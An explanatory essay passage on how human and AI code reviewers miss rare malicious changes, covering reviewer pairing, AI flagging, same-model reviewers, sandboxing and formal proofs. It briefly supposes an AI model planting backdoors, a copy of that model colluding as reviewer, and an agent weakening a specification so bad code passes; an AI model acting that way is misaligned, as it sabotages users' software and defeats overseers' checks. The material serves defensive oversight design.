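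The same reasoning gives a rough model for two reviewers. Let u be the share of malicious changes that nobody on the team would recognise, and s the chance that a reviewer misses one of the others. Then

miss rate of one reviewer = u + (1 − u) × s

miss rate of two reviewers = u + (1 − u) × s²

In every row of this table, one reviewer alone misses 30%:

| Changes nobody would recognise (u) | Missed by both of two reviewers | Missed by all of three reviewers |
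|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Extra reviewers can catch what one reviewer misses through inattention, but they don't help when a disguise fools all of them. Attackers disguise backdoors on purpose, so u may be high.

Reviewers who share habits are more likely to miss the same bugs, even when the code is not especially hard. If both start with the first file and tire by the last, both will be most likely to miss bugs in the last file. In the 2022 experiment on file order, reviewers missed one bug 39% of the time when its file came first and 64% of the time when it came last. Two independent reviewers who reached that file last would both miss the bug 41% of the time, but if one of them worked backwards, both would miss it only 25% of the time. In mammography, however, Kunar and colleagues found no effect of giving two readers the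 images in different orders, and a clinical trial they describe found none either. But those studies changed the order of whole cases, while the code experiment changed the order of files within one case.

People may also read less carefully when they know someone else will check. If a careful reviewer misses 30% of malicious changes, two less careful reviewers whose misses are all independent would still do better together, as long as each misses less than 55% (the square root of 0.3). If nobody would recognise 20% of the malicious changes, that limit on each reviewer's overall miss rate falls to 48%. A team can reduce the risk of careless reading by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished, though both would still know someone else was checking.

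Pairing reviewers who make different mistakes should help more than pairing two who think alike. In *It's not a tumor*, Corbett and Munneke asked volunteers to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that an image contained a target, then averaged the ratings of two people who had not discussed them. The averages distinguished targets from harmless images better than individual ratings did. The benefit was greatest for pairs whose performance was least alike, and the researchers could choose good pairs from their results on a different task. One experiment used mammograms, only 5% of which showed tumours, though volunteers saw each image for just half a second.

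Code reviewers could rate how suspicious a change looks when they approve it. A reviewer who finds a line slightly odd usually has to either approve the change or start an argument, and a rating of 35 out of 100 would record that doubt. Two such ratings on the same change might justify a closer look, even if neither reviewer would have flagged the change alone.

### Asking for the most suspicious line

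A simpler remedy is to change the question. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, volunteers had to identify the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not it contained a target. They couldn't answer "no" and move on, because every display has a most similar item. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, volunteers showed a strong low-prevalence effect under ordinary instructions and no detectable effect with this "similarity search", which needed no training.

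Similarity search seems to help people find a target without making them more willing to act on it. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* repeated the task with Ts among shapes that resembled Ts, and volunteers then had to say whether the item they had chosen was really a T. They were less likely to recognise a true T when Ts were rare. Similarly, people watching road videos clicked on the most hazardous place equally well whether hazards were rare or common, but they less often said that a driver would need to respond when hazards were rare.

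A team could ask each reviewer to name the line that would worry them most if the author were hostile. Reviewers would then have to give some thought to sabotage in every review, and their answers would leave a record others could check. But someone would still have to decide whether to block the change. If a second person spent a minute on each nominated line, 1,000 changes would take about 17 hours, and if only one of those lines was malicious, the prevalence would be 0.1%. Reviewers might also nominate the wrong line, since malicious code can take many forms.

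### Rewards, false feedback and appeals

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rarer targets weakened the low-prevalence effect but did not eliminate it. Larger rewards might do more, since the points that the 36 people in each experiment won earned them only entries in a £25 lottery. In earlier studies, Navalpakkam and colleagues restored the detection of rare targets by paying more for them, but Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, reported contradictory results.

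A bounty for catching malicious code would seldom pay out. If one change in 100,000 is malicious, someone who reviews 2,000 changes a year will meet one about every 50 years. A $10,000 bounty is worth ten cents per change on average, even to a reviewer who never misses. The bounty would also give a dishonest employee a reason to plant a backdoor for a friend to find. Rewards for catching test pull requests would pay out more often, but reviewers might then concentrate on the kinds of flaw that appear in tests.

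Telling people that they are performing badly works better, but it also increases false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 60 volunteers looked for tumours in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block of images, the researchers told one group of volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. These figures were invented. This group missed fewer cancers than volunteers who received no feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not reliably change. Volunteers told that they were doing better than average performed much like those who received no feedback.

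The researchers then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by giving another group discouraging figures about both kinds of mistake. This did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms. People who believe they are making too many mistakes of both kinds may not know which way to adjust.

Reviewers in the same organisation can also discover that feedback is false by comparing their scores. They would then know their employer had lied, and would have little reason to believe the real results of a test programme. Accurate scores might be discouraging enough, given how often reviewers missed the unfamiliar flaw in the 2021 experiment.

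The same researchers tested two honest appeals. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the low-prevalence effect in a search for letters but not in a search for tumours. Explaining the medical importance of the tumour search reduced misses in that search. Each condition had only about 20 people, so these results need repeating, but telling reviewers what a backdoor could do to the software's users takes almost no effort.

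### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested such a request on code. They recruited 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional development experience, and gave them 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code contained two vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

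One group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability was. One of these three also received a checklist of 22 security questions, and another received seven questions chosen for this code. Both lists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
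|---|---|---|---|
| **None about security** | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| **Focus on security** | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| **Focus on security, with 22 questions** | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| **Focus on security, with 7 questions** | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Counting both flaws together, people without security instructions found 12% and the other groups found 54%, so the hit rate rose about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for a short instruction.

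The checklists had no detectable benefit. The groups were too small to rule out a useful one, since the difference between 61% and 68% for MD5 is compatible with an effect anywhere from 13 points worse to 28 points better. But a list of known flaws is unlikely to help much against sabotage that isn't on it.

The reviewers' explanations suggest that the instruction worked because many reviewers without it were thinking about something other than security. One was "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another, who missed the use of MD5, assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". The only reviewer without the instruction who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

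Given these results, reviewers' expectations at the start of a review may cause more misses than the 2021 experiment implied. In that experiment, telling people that the code was vulnerable helped only a quarter of those who had missed the flaw. Here, the instruction removed about half of the misses for MD5 and slightly less than half for the logged password. The two experiments used different flaws, and the 2021 participants had already read the code and passed it, which may have made them reluctant to start again.

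However, the experiment tested an instruction without testing the effect of rarity, since every participant reviewed one change that always contained two flaws. Telling participants that the researchers were interested in security issues also strongly hinted that there was one to find, so the instruction probably made them think a flaw was more likely. The same sentence at the top of every pull request would give no such hint, and reviewers might stop noticing it within a week. Both flaws were also of a kind that developers introduce by accident. A request to look for sabotage might need different wording, such as asking whether the change contains anything its stated purpose does not require.

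### Sending risky changes to a dedicated reviewer

A company could keep the instruction to look for malicious code meaningful by giving it only to certain people. It could send changes to passwords, permissions or build tools to a reviewer whose main job is to look for such code. If attackers favour those areas, malicious changes will also make up a larger share of that reviewer's queue.

Suppose that five of 5,000 changes are malicious, that 500 changes count as risky and that people read everything. Suppose also that the miss rate rises by about 13.5 percentage points with every tenfold drop in prevalence, the average slope between 50% and 1% in the search for tools. The number of malicious changes that reviewers miss then depends on how well the company guesses where attacks will come:

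| Malicious changes in the risky queue | Prevalence in the risky queue | Prevalence elsewhere | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No separate queue** | – | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| **3 of 5** | 0.6% | 0.04% | 2.0 |
| **4 of 5** | 0.8% | 0.02% | 1.8 |
| **5 of 5** | 1% | 0% | 1.5 |

The gain from higher prevalence alone is small, because even a good guess about which changes are risky leaves malicious changes at 1% of the risky queue or less. That gain could also disappear if the other reviewers stop looking for sabotage because it is now someone else's job. If four of the five malicious changes are in the risky queue, those reviewers will then miss the fifth, and expected misses will return to about 2.2. The reviewer who assumed that security was assessed separately shows how easily this could happen.

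The better argument for a dedicated reviewer is that the company can choose someone who is good at finding rare targets. In the mammography study, two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Ability also varies a great deal among untrained people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

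That study also suggests a quick way to choose reviewers. It had 141 students search for letters in two tests, one with targets in 50% of searches and the other with targets in 10%. Students who did well when targets were common usually did well when they were rare (a correlation of 0.67), even though the common-target test took only 54 searches. Scores on that test, together with short tests of memory and attention and a measure of introversion, accounted for more than half of the variation in performance on rare targets. A company could similarly test candidates on a small batch of code with many planted backdoors, which would take hours instead of years. The results would rank the candidates but overstate how many rare backdoors each would catch.

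An attacker who knows the sorting rule can avoid it. The suspicious libarchive change of 2021 replaced one function for printing text with another, so a rule that flags changes involving passwords and permissions would have left it in the ordinary queue. The dedicated reviewer should therefore also get some randomly chosen changes, so that an attacker can't count on avoiding that reviewer in any part of the code. Automatic tools could do some of the sorting, but if a tool misses a disguised change, that change will go to the reviewers least likely to suspect it.

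### Limits on the number and size of changes

Reviewers could also do better if they had less to read and more time for each change. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither made a significant difference for MD5, so time seems to help most with flaws that a reviewer has to work out rather than recognise.

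A limit on the number of changes removes harmless and malicious ones alike, so malicious changes stay just as rare. The limit helps only by giving reviewers more time for each change, and only if the remaining changes wait to be merged. For example, a reviewer might have 400 minutes for 80 changes and need five minutes on average to find a backdoor. In Lijo's model, spending five minutes on each change would catch 63% of the backdoors. Spending ten minutes on each of 40 changes would catch 86% of the backdoors in those 40, but if the team merged the other 40 unread, the reviewer would catch only 43% overall. A daily limit on what each person may review is therefore dangerous unless the team also limits what it merges. If agents can open pull requests all night, limiting merges means slowing the agents down.

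Limits on the size of changes have a similar drawback. A smaller change is easier to understand and has fewer files for a tired reviewer to skim. But splitting every large change into four produces four times as many pull requests with the same number of backdoors. If reviewers respond to how often a pull request turns out to be malicious, the same slope implies that their miss rate would rise by about eight percentage points. It is unknown whether reviewers track this frequency by pull request, by file or by hour of reading. A strict size limit also helps an attacker spread a backdoor over several commits that each look harmless, so someone still needs to read the finished feature as a whole.

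## What do AI reviewers and automatic checks change?

An AI reviewer can read every pull request in a queue and flag the suspicious ones for people to examine. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pull requests are malicious, and the AI flags 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags nine malicious pull requests and about 200 harmless ones, and leaves one malicious pull request among the roughly 9,800 it didn't flag.

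Malicious changes make up 4.3% of the flagged pile, 43 times their share of the original queue. In the unflagged pile they are ten times rarer than before. The table shows what would happen if the miss rate among code reviewers rose by 13.5 percentage points with every tenfold drop in prevalence, the slope from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search for tools:

| | Changes | Malicious | Prevalence | Share missed by people | Expected misses | Reading time at ten minutes each |
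|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI reviewer** | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 44% | 4.4 | 1,667 hours |
| **Flagged pile** | 209 | 9 | 4.3% | 21% | 1.9 | 35 hours |
| **Unflagged pile** | 9,791 | 1 | 0.01% | 57% | 0.6 | 1,632 hours |

The AI reviewer reduces the expected misses from 4.4 to 2.5, even though people become worse at finding what it overlooks (the prevalence paradox). Most of the remaining misses happen when a person dismisses a correct warning. A team could avoid those misses by never merging a flagged change. That would insult a human contributor whose work was harmless, but if an agent wrote the change, the team can discard it and have a different agent redo the task.

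Reviewers also find malicious changes much faster in the flagged pile, at about seven in 35 hours, or one every five hours. In the unflagged pile, finding one takes about 3,800 hours, and probably more, since a change the AI missed may be unusually well disguised. A team with extra time would do better to spend an hour on every flagged change than ten minutes on every unflagged one.

All of this depends on the AI raising few false alarms. If it flagged 10% of harmless changes instead of 2%, it would flag about 1,000 changes in total, and fewer than 1% of them would be malicious.

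### How people respond to flags

Since the late 1990s, breast screening has used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested a version that resembles the two piles. They asked 152 students to examine 300 mammograms each, 10% of which showed cancer. A simulated system flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 healthy ones, so cancer was present in 18% of the flagged images and 5% of the unflagged images.

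Students missed more of the cancers that the system hadn't flagged, and raised more false alarms on images that it had flagged. They needed stronger evidence to report cancer in unflagged images, which was partly reasonable because cancer was rarer there. But the wording of the messages also mattered. Students who saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on unflagged images missed more cancers overall than students who saw messages only on suspicious images. The students who missed the fewest saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others.

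This suggests that a code review tool should warn about suspicious changes and show nothing for the rest. A green badge reading "no problems found" might make reviewers less careful. However, the experiment had no group that worked without any messages, so it can't show whether the absence of a message is itself harmful.

The timing of a flag also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), volunteers searched mammograms on which a red box sometimes marked a suspicious area. They missed 29% of cancers when the box appeared with the image, but 21% when they first answered without the box, then saw it and answered again. False alarms did not rise significantly. A code review tool could likewise hide the AI's opinion until the reviewer has recorded their own.

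It is a little worrying that the improvement came from images where the box marked the wrong place. People took only about half a second over their second answer, compared with 1.3 seconds over the first. Kunar thinks they probably didn't search again but took the box as a sign that they had missed something. A "yes" counted as a hit even if the person had the wrong spot in mind. A code reviewer who rejects a whole change for the wrong reason still stops the backdoor, but one who corrects the flagged line and approves the rest lets it through. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also raises the possibility that false marks make people stop searching early.

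In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers gave a first answer and could then choose whether to see the box. They asked for it on only 34% of images and missed more cancers than when it appeared automatically. So a team that wants a second opinion on every change can't rely on reviewers to ask for one.

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) tested whether it helps people to know how accurate an AI is. About 640 people searched for cancers, which appeared in 6% of images. The simulated AI marked 33%, 67% or 83% of cancers correctly, and half of the people who used it knew the figure. Knowing it made no difference to misses, but it increased false alarms and lowered sensitivity. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* used words instead of numbers and had a more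 encouraging result. As Patterson and Kunar summarise it, people relied less on a system when the researchers described it as more fallible.

Kunar and colleagues also compared each version of the AI with no AI. People missed fewer cancers as the AI's accuracy rose, but even the best version didn't reduce misses by a statistically significant amount. Each person saw only 12 cancers, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, people working with an AI that finds 83% of targets don't necessarily find 83% themselves.

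Those participants had no medical training, and radiologists may handle flags better. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, but they also dismissed a small number of correct AI warnings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled replacing one of the two human readers with an AI for some women. One version cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening had found. Another cut it by 37% and missed none. At least one person still read every mammogram in both versions, so these results support having fewer people read the unflagged mammograms, but they don't show that nobody needs to read them.

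### Whether AI reviewers respond to rarity

An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier pull requests can't fall into a habit of approving them after many harmless ones. But its instructions may include information about how reliable the author is, which can have a similar effect.

Lijo tested this in October 2026. A Claude model checked short AI-written briefs, each containing nine financial figures about three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of the companies' financial statements at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Its instructions said to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

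In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. These are the results for 40 reviews under each instruction:

| What the instructions said | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| **30% of briefs contain an error (true)** | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| **3% of briefs contain an error (false)** | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

The model stopped looking for errors but didn't become more tolerant of them. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The result is therefore more like early quitting in people than like a stricter criterion. The model also tended to check either everything or nothing. When the instructions gave an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

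A warning didn't fix the problem. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the author's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection. A team would therefore be wiser to leave an agent's good record out of the reviewer's instructions than to include it with a warning.

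The model behaved sensibly given the trade-off in its instructions, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. The same calculation could lead it to check for rare backdoors. If one change in 1,000 is malicious and a full check takes 27 minutes, checking is worthwhile if a missed backdoor does harm equivalent to more than 450 hours of work.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about rare malicious code. It tested one model on financial briefs, with the costs written into the instructions, and nine lookups were always enough to find the error. It also varied the error rate the model expected, not how many errors it had seen. Lijo acknowledges that the experiment could not measure misses when errors are truly rare, because the set of briefs with a 2% error rate happened to contain no errors.

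Like people, AI reviewers may also need to be told what to look for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI models reviewing research papers caught only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. The human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study responded even more strongly when told to look for security flaws.

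That study used older AI models, and current code reviewers do much better. In late 2026, Yang, Lee and colleagues found in *CyberDual* that three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of planted vulnerabilities. The reviewers were told that most changes were safe, but every change in the test contained a vulnerability. The example's 90% catch rate is therefore realistic for this kind of test, but its 2% false alarm rate is still a guess, and so is the catch rate when nearly every change is harmless.

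### When the writer and the reviewer are similar models

A company may use the same AI model to write code and to review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this adds little protection, because models from one family share their design, training data and blind spots. If one model misses a flaw, the other will probably miss it too. The problem is worse if the reviewer has no separate statement of what the code should do, because it can then check only whether the code is internally consistent.

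There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. The second finding suggests that using two highly accurate AI reviewers may not solve the problem. However, most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where two models can pick the same wrong answer.

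Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code, tutorials and scripts, with 150 planted errors. All 30 came from one Claude model. These are the shares of errors that different reviews found:

- Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7%.
- One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

The apparent benefit of mixing models may only reflect GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. A cheaper model from a third company scored no higher than the model that had written the work, so using another developer's model does not guarantee a better review.

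Chance variation can also look like a difference between models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a comparison in which two models reviewed the same code and each found problems that the other missed. The paper warns against concluding much from this, because the comparison didn't measure how much one model's findings vary between runs. In another of the paper's tests, two runs of the same design found 15 and 20 of 24 planted defects.

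Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on planted vulnerabilities. A reviewer from a second company caught about nine in ten of all the vulnerabilities, but only about two thirds of those that a Claude reviewer had missed. The two rates should have been about the same if the reviewers' misses were unrelated, so some flaws are evidently hard for both.

A second reviewer that catches two thirds of the first one's misses would still be very useful. In the example with 10,000 pull requests, the expected number of malicious changes in the unflagged pile would fall from one to one third. If the second reviewer also wrongly flagged 2% of harmless changes, mostly ones the first had not flagged, the flagged pile would almost double to about 405 changes, and people would have another 33 hours of reading.

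None of these experiments covers a model that inserts malicious code on purpose. A copy of that model, used as the reviewer, might recognise the backdoor and approve it because it has the same aim. That failure would not come from shared blind spots, and a better prompt would probably not prevent it. A company worried about this has more reason to choose a reviewer from another developer than Song's results alone provide.

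### Isolation and permissions

Some protections work even if every reviewer misses the malicious change. The simplest is to run a program where it can do little damage. An image converter only needs to read one file and write another, so an operator can run it in an isolated environment without access to the internet, passwords or other files. Code hidden in the converter to steal passwords could then neither read them nor send them anywhere.

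Restricted permissions apply the same idea to the people and programs that build software. An agent that fixes spelling mistakes in the documentation doesn't need permission to change the login code, and an agent that writes code doesn't need permission to merge it. The program that runs a project's tests shouldn't have access to the key used to sign official releases, because the tests run code that nobody has reviewed yet.

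These limits don't weaken when attacks are rare. A rule that blocks internet access works the same on the millionth run as on the first. But the low-prevalence effect can return if a person has to approve requests for more access and nearly all of them are harmless. These requests are still much easier to spot than a backdoor. A reviewer who doesn't understand why a line of code changes a number can still reasonably ask why an image converter suddenly needs the internet.

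Isolation helps least where a program needs dangerous powers to do its job. A login system has to read passwords and decide who gets in, so a backdoor there can misuse permissions the system already has. Strict isolation could have limited what an attacker reached through the vsFTPd backdoor to the files the server handled, but a file-transfer server may hold exactly the files an attacker wants.

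### Machine-checked proofs

A test shows that a program behaves properly on the inputs someone tried, while a formal proof can show that it does so on every possible input, within stated limits. A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is the form a computer runs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. The project turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program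 many varied inputs to see whether it crashes, into exact statements of what must never happen, and Claude then proved those statements. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Proving that a library cannot have certain memory errors could remove one of the best disguises for malicious code, the memory error that looks like an accident. A change that introduces one of those errors will make the proof fail, however innocent it looks and however rare such changes are. The team would have to check the proof again after every change. Harmless changes would often break it too, and someone, probably an AI, would have to repair it. If the proof couldn't be repaired, the team would have a good reason to look at the change closely.

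EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 ways of running the libraries' code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Code that those tests never reach could still contain a memory error. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers an x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, so the choice of chip may soon matter less.

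More basically, a program can do harm without crashing. A hidden password that lets an attacker log in need not cause any memory error, so a proof that the program never crashes would still hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof verifies only its own model of the program and its own specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. The paper argues that writing proofs has become so much easier that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove.

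For some code, a fuller specification is possible. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. An attacker would find it much harder to hide a change to this code's output, because the standard determines what that output may be. A team could similarly try to prove that its login system never admits anyone without a valid password. A whole web shop or office program is much harder to specify, because people often work out what they want only as they build it.

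Someone also has to protect the specification. An agent that can edit both the code and its specification can make a bad change pass by weakening the specification. People should therefore review every change to a specification. These changes should be much rarer than changes to code, and a specification is usually much shorter than its proof, so reviewers could read each one slowly.
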